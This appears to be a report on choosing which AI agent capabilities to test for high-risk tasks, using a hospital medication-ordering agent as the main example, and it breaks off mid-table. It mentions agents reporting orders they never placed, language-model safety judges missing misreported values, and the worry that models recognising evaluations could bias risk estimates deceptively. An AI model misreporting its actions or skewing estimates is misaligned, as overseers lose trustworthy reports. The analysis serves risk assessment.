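# Using Expert Judgement to Choose Which AI Agent Capabilities Matter in High-Risk Tasks

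## What is being chosen, and why experts are asked

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. Some agents now do high-risk tasks, in which an error or misuse could cause severe or irreversible harm. People deciding whether to let an agent do such a task want to forecast how it will go. Nobody has time to test everything an agent can do with equal care, so someone has to choose which capabilities to measure as inputs to the forecast. A capability is something an agent can do reliably enough for a tester to check, such as calculating a dose or finding a software flaw. Disasters are too rare to provide much evidence about which capabilities matter, so the choice is usually left to domain experts, such as clinicians or security engineers. They have working knowledge of the task or the danger but may know little about AI.

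### An agent that orders medication

One example is an agent that handles medication orders in a hospital. It opens the patient's electronic record, looks up recent laboratory results, works out whether the patient needs a drug and how much, submits the order, and writes a note of what it did.

Oracle (2026) sells a clinical agent that listens to appointments and drafts orders, including prescriptions, for a physician to review and approve, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* describes a 12-month pilot in Utah that gives an AI system more autonomy on a narrower task, renewing prescriptions for 192 common drugs. A physician oversees its first 250 renewals, and after that no human checks the individual decisions. Most hospitals are more cautious. The executives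 in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* mostly use agents for administrative work, where they can tolerate some errors.

The difference between Oracle's product and the Utah pilot matters for the rest of this report. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy and draws one of its main boundaries here, between agents that need a person to authorise each action and agents that act within set limits without case-by-case approval. Suppose the hospital agent is of the second kind, so that only the hospital's software and staff can stop a bad order before it reaches the patient.

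Such an agent has dozens of capabilities. It has to match the order to the right patient, read a potassium level, convert units, notice an allergy, and report truthfully whether the order went through. It also has to lay out its notes neatly and file them under the right heading. A badly laid-out note is annoying, but a potassium dose ten times too high can stop a patient's heart. A capability's criticality is how much the expected harm changes when it fails or, in cases of misuse, succeeds.

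Criticality depends on how much harm an error does, and has little to do with how common the error is. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, keeps a list of drugs that need special safeguards. Its *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines these drugs by the greater harm that mistakes with them cause, whether or not those mistakes are more frequent than with other drugs.

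Nobody observes a capability directly, so a forecaster uses an indicator, a measurement that stands in for it, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A forecasting variable is a quantity chosen because knowing its value should change the forecast. A critical capability can be a poor forecasting variable. If every agent on the market matched orders to patients perfectly, patient matching would be just as critical, but learning an agent's score on it would not change anyone's forecast.

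### Costly failures and dangerous successes

The hospital agent causes harm when a capability fails, but in other high-risk tasks the harm comes from a capability that works. For example, an agent that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous if someone uses it to break into the hospital's network.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering to AI, separates these cases into incompetence-based and competence-based hazards, though people often group them together as "dangerous capabilities". It describes a competence-based hazard as "succeeding at something we don't want". This category is broader than misuse, since an agent can skilfully pursue a harmful plan even when no person intends harm. The two hazards can also combine. An agent that plans well but predicts side effects poorly may carry out an unsafe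 plan efficiently.

The distinction affects how to read a test score and which testing errors matter most. A higher score is reassuring for dose calculation but, for this purpose, worrying for breaking into networks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that testers often fail to draw out everything a system can do, so a test gives only a lower bound on ability. Underestimating the agent's ability errs on the side of caution if the worry is that it will get doses wrong, but hides the danger if the worry is that it will help an attacker.

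The same capability can help or harm. The ability to find software flaws protects a hospital when its own engineers use the agent and threatens it when a criminal does, so an expert cannot rate how critical the capability is without knowing who is using it and for what.

### The expected loss from one capability

For costly failures, the idea of criticality has a simple arithmetic form. The expected loss from capability *i* over some period is

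**expected loss = n × f × (1 − d) × s**

where *n* is the number of times the agent uses the capability, *f* is the share of uses in which it fails, *d* is the chance that someone or something catches the error before it does harm, and *s* is the average cost of an error that gets through.

If the failure rate *f* rises by one percentage point, the expected loss rises by 0.01 × n × (1 − d) × s. So n × (1 − d) × s, which does not depend on *f*, is a fair measure of criticality. Dose calculation is still among an agent's most critical capabilities even if the agent hardly ever gets a dose wrong.

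The number of uses, *n*, is easy to find because a hospital can count its orders. Tests can supply *f*, though not always in a usable form. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two agents, built on freely downloadable models, through MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated record system, plus 15 added medication tasks. The benchmark's grader accepted 48% of one agent's runs and 45% of the other's. These figures give a failure rate for whole tasks, but a forecaster can't tell from them which capability failed. A stricter rule-based checker gave more detail about the failures. It found at least one broken rule in a quarter of the 1,260 runs, most often a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or an action that the agent reported as done but never submitted. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 longer tasks from real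 consultation cases, has checkpoints within each task to help show where an agent fails.

Testing can also partly establish *d*, the chance of catching an error, but the test is of the hospital rather than the agent. The Leapfrog Group, a US patient-safety organisation, runs an exercise in which prescribers enter unsafe orders for fictitious patients into their hospital's live system and record which ones trigger a warning. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from hospitals that all used the same commercial drug database. In 2018 the average hospital's system flagged 96.6% of orders for a drug the patient was allergic to, but 36.1% of orders for a drug that was wrong for the patient's diagnosis. If the agent makes the two errors equally often and they do equal damage, using these figures as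 *d* in the formula gives the diagnosis error an expected loss nearly 19 times as large (0.639 against 0.034), purely because the hospital's software flags it less often.

Those figures are old, and overall scores on the exercise have since risen to about 75%. The more lasting lesson is that hospitals vary widely. In 2018, overall scores ranged from 24.2% to 100% among hospitals using the same underlying database, and Co and colleagues attributed the variation mainly to how each hospital had configured it. The same agent could therefore be tolerable in one hospital and lethal in another. The true *d* may also well be lower, because a warning catches an error only if somebody heeds it.

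A hospital might add a second AI system to check the first. Ghafouri tested this by planting single errors in correct runs and asking six language models to judge whether each run was safe. On average the judges flagged 93% of doses that were wrong by a factor of ten, but only 49% of cases in which the agent misreported a value from the record. If one run in a hundred contained a fault, three quarters of even the best judge's warnings would be false alarms, and staff who get used to false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

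The remaining quantity is *s*, the harm done by an error that gets through, which tests can't determine. Ghafouri sorted the planted errors into four tiers of potential harm, using rules based on a standard index of medication errors, and no clinician reviewed the result. Under these rules, a dose ten times too high belongs in the top tier and a dose ten times too low in the tier below. Leaving out magnesium for a patient whose level is under 1.0 mg/dL also belongs in the top tier. A clinician might reasonably ask why giving such a patient a tenth of the dose is a full tier less harmful than giving none. There may be a good answer, but it would have to come from someone who has treated such patients.

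The formula is crude. It puts deaths and extra bed-days on one scale, which is a judgement about values as much as medicine. Adding up the losses from several capabilities also assumes that each failure does its damage separately, when two errors in the same order may be far worse together. And the formula only suits cases like the hospital one. For deliberate harm, the number of people who try would have to replace *n*, and uplift would have to replace *f*. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that comes from using an AI system. Even that version is a simplification, because an attack is usually a chain of steps.

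### Choosing a variable and estimating its value

Selection means deciding whether a capability, such as dose calculation, belongs in the forecast. Estimation means working out how often the agent gets it wrong, such as in 0.4% of doses (an invented figure). Experts may do either job, but someone who is good at one may not be good at the other.

More testing can correct a bad estimate, but a capability left off the list has no estimate to correct. It adds zero to the forecaster's total expected losses, however many patients it harms. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a related point about whole scenarios in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. They write that a risk model that covers only some of the ways things can go wrong may give only a lower bound on the risk. They also note that modelers choose variables before estimating any parameters,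 and that this choice is hard to revisit later.

Including every variable is not practical, because each one needs its own estimate and variables can depend on each other. Five variables have ten possible pairwise dependencies, and ten have forty-five. Most current risk models deal with this by assuming that the variables are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of a task tends to be good at the others.

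The two hospital studies show how much selections of errors can differ. Ghafouri's eight error types include ordering for the wrong patient, swapping units, and reporting an order that the agent never placed. The Leapfrog exercise, as Co and colleagues used it, covers allergies, drug interactions, duplicate treatments and the patient's age. Both lists include wrong doses but otherwise have little in common. They differ because Ghafouri's covers what an agent does inside a record system, while Leapfrog's covers what prescribing software should notice. A forecast built on either list alone would leave out errors on the other that could kill a patient.

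Much of what AI researchers call expert elicitation is estimation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each parameter of the risk model already has an indicator before experts estimate the parameter's value at each level of AI capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise describes asking specialists how likely a step in a scenario is, given a measured capability. Evidence that experts answer such questions well would not show that they had picked the right questions.

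### Why data seldom settle the choice

In principle, a forecaster could choose the capabilities without asking experts. They could record each agent's score on every capability and who was harmed across thousands of deployments, then use a statistical method to identify which scores predicted harm.

Serious errors are hard to measure when they are rare. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without one, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. In a hospital that places 1,000 orders a day, a 1% rate would mean ten serious errors daily. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Learning from data which failures kill would be harder still, because it would require many deaths, each traced to its cause. Even Ghafouri, who planted errors on purpose, had only 12 of 416 in the top tier of harm.

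The largest dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons, have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a risk model against such events until they occur, and the model's purpose is to prevent them.

Records of smaller incidents are of little use for choosing which capabilities matter. According to the workshop participants, such records often show that something went wrong but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used, and it can be hard to tell the system's contribution from that of the people around it.

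Agents also change faster than records of their failures build up. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that, for this reason, past failures may be a poor guide to future ones. If a hospital's earlier system only drafted notes, the hospital has no record of that system placing orders for the wrong patient, but this isn't evidence that a new agent that can place orders will avoid the mistake. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because they can't distinguish between agents once all of them score near the top.

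Forecasts can even distort the data later used to judge them, because people act on them. In *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) call this the problem of self-negating forecasts. If a hospital expects dosing errors and has a pharmacist check every dose, the errors stop reaching patients, and a few years later the records suggest that dose calculation was never much of a problem.

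Expert judgement does not replace data. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no evidence to start from, and that elicitation is increasingly relied on partly to make up for weak tests. In practice, expert judgement and data work best together. ISMP drew on survey results, error reports and expert review when it added injections of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to its high-alert list in 2024, according to AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), an entry on a US government patient-safety site. Error reports can show that a mistake has happened, but someone still has to decide that this drug, out of the thousands in a hospital pharmacy, belongs on the list.

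## Who is asked: domain experts, forecasters and language models

Pharmacists and doctors are the obvious people to decide which drugs a hospital should treat with special care, but it is less obvious who should decide which capabilities of a medication agent to test. A pharmacist knows that a tenfold error in a potassium dose can kill, and which mistakes a ward nurse is likely to spot. An AI researcher knows that agents sometimes report orders they never placed, which a pharmacist used to working with people might not think of. A trained forecaster may know none of this, but has practice at turning "that hardly ever happens" into a number and checking it against how often similar things have happened.

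### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of AI

Jackson and colleagues rate domain experts as the most valid source of estimates for AI risk models, but a scarce one. Participants in their 22-expert workshop added that meaningful estimates need people who know both the domain and AI, who are even rarer. This shortage may ease as more professionals work with AI systems. Until then, a panel can combine specialists, such as a pharmacist and an AI researcher, though together they may miss things that one person with both kinds of knowledge would notice.

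Forecasters might be able to substitute for domain experts. Some participants thought that good generalists, including superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), could match specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted that this would hold for technical questions, such as how much a given AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack, and participants did not settle the question. The case for using forecasters in selection looks weaker, because a good forecaster can look up how often hospitals make potassium errors only if they already know that potassium is worth checking.

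Using forecasters alongside specialists makes more sense. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, domain experts make the estimates after simple exercises in judging probabilities, while superforecasters instead question the experts' reasons during the group discussion.

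### Recruiting a panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) relied on a panel of nine cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They may not be typical, since experts already worried about AI are probably more willing to give up the time to join. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the experts' work on a single risk model at up to a month, part-time, because a model can contain tens of parameters and experts estimate most of them at about five levels of AI capability.

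Those nine experts estimated how much AI would add to the risk in one scenario, a ransomware attack. Only four experts helped develop the list of nine scenarios, and a single expert reviewed each model's baseline, meaning the risk without AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of that kind of review. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, the modellers falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and he was shown the wrong numbers. To learn something about selection, the modellers could instead have deleted a step from the attack and checked whether he asked for it.

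The right size for a panel depends on which job it has. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ because the experts read the same journals and trained in the same places. Averaging *n* of them leaves an error with variance

**σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]**

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, an invented figure, going from nine experts to 22 reduces the typical error by only about 6%, and adding more experts never removes the error they share. Adding experts helps more with selecting capabilities. If each expert has a one in ten chance of thinking of some obscure capability, and they think independently, the chance that at least one names it is 61% with nine experts and 90% with 22. But pharmacists from the same school may all forget the same capability, so for selection it's worth recruiting people with different backgrounds,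 even if some of them are worse at estimating probabilities.

Staff of the companies that build AI systems often know the most about how those systems fail, but their employers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Participants in the workshop thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and outsiders to challenge it with their own information.

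A sensible rule would be to let AI company staff add capabilities to the list but not remove them, because their conflict of interest matters less when they raise a problem than when they dismiss one. If an engineer warns that the company's agent mixes up patients with similar names, anyone can run a test to check. But the panel has only the engineer's word if the engineer argues that patient matching is solved and needs no test.

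Recruiters also can't rely on reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and then had them answer the questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings were a poor guide to who gave accurate answers. Once a recruiter has found several people who know the subject, then, seniority is a bad way to choose between them. The study doesn't show that expertise is worthless, because everyone in the comparison had some.

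### Track records on AI

A recruiter could instead look at past forecasts, which for AI mostly concern how fast the technology improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

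Some of the forecasts were far off. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability. AI systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

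Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still often too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

This scoring is rough, and the scorer was also a contestant. The questions are also related, because progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so anyone who bet on that would have done well on nearly all of them. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters seem to have failed at one thing, expecting an unusually fast trend to continue, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are bad at forecasting AI in general. Their habit of trusting long-run averages usually serves them well.

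The practical approach for a panel on a high-risk task is to avoid asking how fast AI will improve. A pharmacist asked how much harm agents will do next year must also estimate how good agents will be by then. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* separates the two questions by telling experts to suppose that an AI system can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then asking what would follow. Conditional questions don't fully protect the selection stage from experts' views on AI progress, because an expert who thinks a capability is ten years away may leave it off the list. Todd's results suggest that experts have been making this mistake.

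### Testing the experts: Cooke's classical model

Another way to find out who is accurate is to test panel members before relying on them. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It scores each expert on questions with known answers, then gives the better scorers more weight on the panel's actual questions.

**Seed questions** are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. The analyst often writes about ten. For a medication agent, a seed question might be how many of 1,000 runs in an unpublished trial contained a wrong dose. Experts answer each question with three numbers: a median, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

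**Calibration score.** The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The analyst measures how far the actual shares, *s*, are from these expected shares, *p*, by adding up over the four bins

**D = Σ s × ln(s/p)**

where an empty bin counts as zero. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is larger than 2 × N × D. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 in the four bins. Then D is 0.311, 2 × N × D is 6.22, and the score is about 0.10.

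**Information score.** An expert could avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges, so the model also gives credit for narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a scale that covers everyone's answers with a margin at each end, then calculates the share of that scale, *r*, that each of the expert's bins takes up. The information score is Σ p × ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. It is higher when the expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the scale.

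The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to get a weight. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero, and the analyst rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%. The panel's answer to each real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In this invented example, three experts answer the same ten questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every question has a scale from 0 to 100 and every expert always gives 50 as the median. The cut-off is 0.05.

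| Expert | 90% range | True answers outside it | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 80 | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.125 | 69% |
| B | 30 to 70 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 31% |
| C | 40 to 60 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

Expert C appears the most precise, but the cut-off reduces C's weight to zero. Without the cut-off, C's weight would still be only about 1%, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores here differ by a factor of five. In practice, calibration determines which experts receive any meaningful weight, and information mostly distinguishes among those who pass the cut-off.

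The alternative is to give everyone the same weight, which needs no seed questions and avoids offending experts. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one study when tested on the same questions used to set them, but reusing those questions favours performance weights. In a fairer test, which set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, judged by the product of calibration and information.

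That is good evidence for the method, but on the held-out questions the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equal-weighted ones. They scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Whether the narrower ranges justify the poorer calibration depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to avoid being surprised by a rare disaster might reasonably prefer a range that is too wide.

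A ten-question test can also make a poorly calibrated expert look well calibrated. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten questions. Weighting experts by performance also sometimes makes little difference. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) checked medians from a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, and one was about the same with performance weights as with equal weights.

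The larger difficulty in using Cooke's model to choose capabilities is that it scores numerical estimates, whereas experts would be giving a list of capabilities. An analyst could partly address this by giving experts a hospital's unpublished error reports, with the outcomes removed, and asking what share of the serious harm came from each type of mistake. An expert who estimated these shares accurately would have shown some sense of what matters in medication orders. But the reports would describe mistakes by people and older software, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to agents.

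### Panels of language models

Because experts are scarce and expensive, several groups have tried replacing them with language models, which also underlie most current agents. They usually give one model a series of personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and prompt each for an estimate with reasons.

Quarks, Tlaie Boria and colleagues (2025) tested such a panel in *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the researchers had a model answer as five detailed cybersecurity personas and averaged the five answers. In the first of four tests, the panel used only written descriptions to tell harder tasks from easier ones in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. In the second, it estimated more uplift when told to assume a more capable AI system. In the third, its estimates moved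 in sensible directions when the researchers made the attacker stronger or the defences better. In the fourth, it closely matched one of two groups of human experts, both in the trend of its estimates and in the reasons it gave.

The first three tests check coherence, and a panel could pass them even if every estimate were half the true value. The fourth compares the panel's estimates with those of two human groups, which disagreed with each other. The groups came from a workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), where participants estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with help from an AI system of a given ability. They had different ideas of what solving a hacking puzzle implied about writing real malware, and each group was too small to support statistical conclusions. Lorenz and Fritz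 calculated that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Nobody knows which group was right, so it's hard to give a panel much credit for matching one of them.

To test estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for various AI agents, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the others. They tried this with five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the best when the study began but aren't now. For those two, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Their estimates were typically off by about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average success rate of the remaining agents.

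These numbers are impressive, but they are less relevant to choosing capabilities than they seem. One reason is that on BountyBench, the benchmark with the most varied tasks, part of the correlation comes from knowing that some types of task are easier than others. Among results for the same type of task, GPT-5.1's and Opus 4.1's correlation was 0.71 rather than 0.95 or more.

When Lorenz and Fritz made both the agents and the benchmarks anonymous, the correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.30. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while describing the benchmark alone barely helped. The panel's skill therefore seems to lie largely in its knowledge of which AI systems are good. That helps in estimating a score, but choosing what to test requires knowledge of what a task demands, and this experiment provides little evidence that the panel had it.

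The test also used a single round of answers, so it did not assess the full Delphi procedure, in which panellists read a summary of each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three human-expert studies with language models. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the nearer human group by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. In the ransomware study that Murray and colleagues ran, both models were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. In the ice-sheet study, both models' median for sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

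One disagreement between the language models and the human experts came from a misread question. The ransomware briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five personas on each panel multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answer was then within 6% of the human median. This is an advantage of using models, since it would be harder to ask nine busy security experts to start again.

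### Five personas and one mind

A simulated panel may have far fewer independent opinions than members. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after reading the summary of the group's views. The same persona on two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 points apart afterwards. When they replaced the malware study's specialists with five copies of a generic superforecaster, the panel's estimates moved by two or three points.

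In the earlier formula, ρ is close to 1, so adding personas achieves very little. This is a problem for estimation because the panel looks more certain than it should. On the benchmarks, the personas' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Murray and colleagues also found that their simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI. The problem is probably worse for selection, where more people are included so that someone will think of what the others missed. Anyone who uses simulated panels should at least build them from models made by different companies.

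The most fundamental objection is that the method is circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the panel consists of the same kind of system whose risks it is meant to assess. They worry that as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates may become biased in ways that serve some other goal. Models may also miss risks without having any such goal. In the hospital experiment described earlier, language models acting as safety judges missed about half of the cases in which an agent misreported a value from a patient's record. A model that misses such an error when judging an agent's work may also fail to list it as a risk.

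One reply is that researchers can check the panel on questions with known answers, as Lorenz and Fritz did. Models have done well on such checks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters for the first time on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. These results are better evidence of competence than of lack of bias, because a deceptive model could mislead people only on questions where they can't check its answers.

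Another reply is to compare the models' forecasts with people's. If models understate the dangers of AI, their forecasts should be lower. The institute's panel of four models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic, gave a 6% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while its human experts gave 2% in answer to a similar question. In the ransomware study, though, the simulated experts estimated less total risk than the human ones. The differences don't run consistently in one direction, which is mildly reassuring, but the four models' answers to the catastrophe question ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the result depends heavily on which model is asked.

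The last reply is a practical one, that human experts can't fill in hundreds of parameters every time a new AI system comes out. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the circularity is a reason to combine models with human oversight rather than to exclude the models. They add that policymakers may trust human judgement more even where the models are as accurate. Murray and colleagues already combine the two. Simulated experts produced the uplift estimates for their nine risk models, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. A reviewer can remove a bad number fairly easily, but to catch a missing capability they would need to draw up their own list before seeing the one the models produced.

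## Breaking a task into steps, failures and capabilities

If a reviewer drawing up their own list asks a pharmacist which capabilities matter, the pharmacist may just name whatever comes to mind. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, recommend asking experts about their work instead of about AI. They argue that experts may be poor at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system will get wrong, but they know what their own work requires, and those requirements change much more slowly than AI does. The interviewer still has to turn that knowledge into a list of things that someone can test.

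### Interviewing an expert about the job

One way to start is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into steps. The interviewer asks what the expert is trying to achieve, what they do to achieve it, and what would make them do something different. The analyst writes down the steps and a plan for when to do each one. For the hospital agent, the result might look like this:

Goal: correct a patient's low potassium level

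1. Open the right patient's record.
2. Find the latest potassium result.
3. Decide whether the patient needs potassium.
4. Work out the dose.
5. Submit the order.
6. Check that the order went through, and record it.

Plan: do steps 1 to 3. If the patient needs potassium, do steps 4 to 6. Otherwise, write a note and stop.

The analyst can break down any of these steps further. Working out the dose, for example, includes checking the patient's kidney function, counting the potassium they already receive, and converting units. A traditional rule is to stop dividing a step when the chance of someone failing at it, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is acceptably small.

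That rule works less well for agents. According to Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, the method's developers wanted to find out what training people needed. A trainer has no reason to break down a step that any adult can do. Prunty and colleagues warn that AI systems don't reliably have the basic abilities that adults share, so a tester may need to split "open the right patient's record" into several parts, even though a trainer would leave it whole.

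AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from a US government health agency, notes that the method takes a long time for large tasks and mostly describes the work without analysing it. A description of how a job normally goes may also give little information about how it goes wrong.

The critical incident technique starts from particular events instead. The psychologist John Flanagan developed it from wartime research on US aircrews and described it in *The critical incident technique* (1954). An interviewer might ask a pharmacist about a time when a potassium order went wrong, or nearly did, then ask what led up to it, what each person did, and what happened as a result. The interviewer also asks about times when someone handled a situation especially well. The interviewer records what people did, with as little opinion as possible, and the analyst sorts the incidents into types of behaviour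 that made a difference, such as "checked what was already in the drip before ordering more". Flanagan suggested collecting incidents until another hundred add only two or three new behaviours.

A list of behaviours may leave out how the expert knew what to do. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, extended Flanagan's technique to find this out. The method grew out of a project with fire commanders, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer picks one difficult, unusual incident and goes through it several times with the expert, first to get the story and then to build a timeline. Later passes cover what the expert noticed at each decision, what it meant to them, and what a beginner might have missed.

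Suppose a pharmacist describes in an interview how they stopped a potassium order that looked correct. The patient's latest result was very low, but the level had been normal that morning and nothing had happened to explain the drop. The pharmacist suspected that a nurse had taken the blood from an arm with a drip in it, which can dilute the sample. The task analysis lists this step only as "find the latest potassium result". The interview reveals a harder capability, recognising when a result is too odd to act on, and gives the tester a case to try on the agent.

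### Working forwards and backwards from failures

Safety engineers start from what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each step of a task could fail (its failure modes) and what would follow. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) breaks the use of a blood glucose meter into seven steps, from inserting a test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For each step, the analyst asks what errors someone might make, in what circumstances, what harm could result, and how to prevent or limit that harm. The FDA recommends a mixed team, which might include someone who uses the device, a clinical expert and a design engineer.

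In a fault tree, the analyst instead starts with a disaster, such as potassium stopping a patient's heart, and works back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

In an invented example, out of 10,000 orders, the agent gets the dose badly wrong in four, picks the wrong patient in three and misreads the potassium level in three. Any of these errors could be fatal, so the analyst puts them under an OR gate and adds them to get ten. The hospital's software and staff let half of the errors through, and the nurse giving the drug misses a fifth of those. An error reaches the patient only if both checks miss it, so the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies, which leaves one potentially fatal order in 10,000. If the hospital let the agent control the infusion pump directly, there would be no nurse's check and the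 rate would be five times as high.

Multiplying is only right if the checks are independent, and a nurse may check less carefully when the software has raised no objection. An event tree can handle this because it starts with an error and gives each possible next event its own branch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 orders are for ten times the right dose. The software flags 800 of them and misses 200, and staff override 240 of the 800 warnings. The nurse catches 60% of the orders with an overridden warning but only 40% of those with no warning. The nurse therefore misses 96 of the first group and 120 of the second, or 216 altogether, so *d* in the earlier formula, the chance of catching an error, is 78.4%.

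The event tree also adds heeding the software's warnings to the list of capabilities. Testers need to assess this if the agent answers the warnings itself. None of the six steps in the task analysis covers it, because they describe an order that raises no warning.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst first draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. Then, for each command a controller can give, the analyst looks for four kinds of danger:

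- The controller doesn't give the command when safety requires it.
- The controller gives it when it is unsafe.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or continues too long.

### Two lists for one job

These methods can produce quite different lists. Suppose a crew needs to repair a transformer. An agent in the electricity company's control room has to switch it off, tell the crew to start, and switch it back on when they finish. A team that lists failures step by step might produce this:

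| Step | What could go wrong | Capability to test |
|---|---|---|
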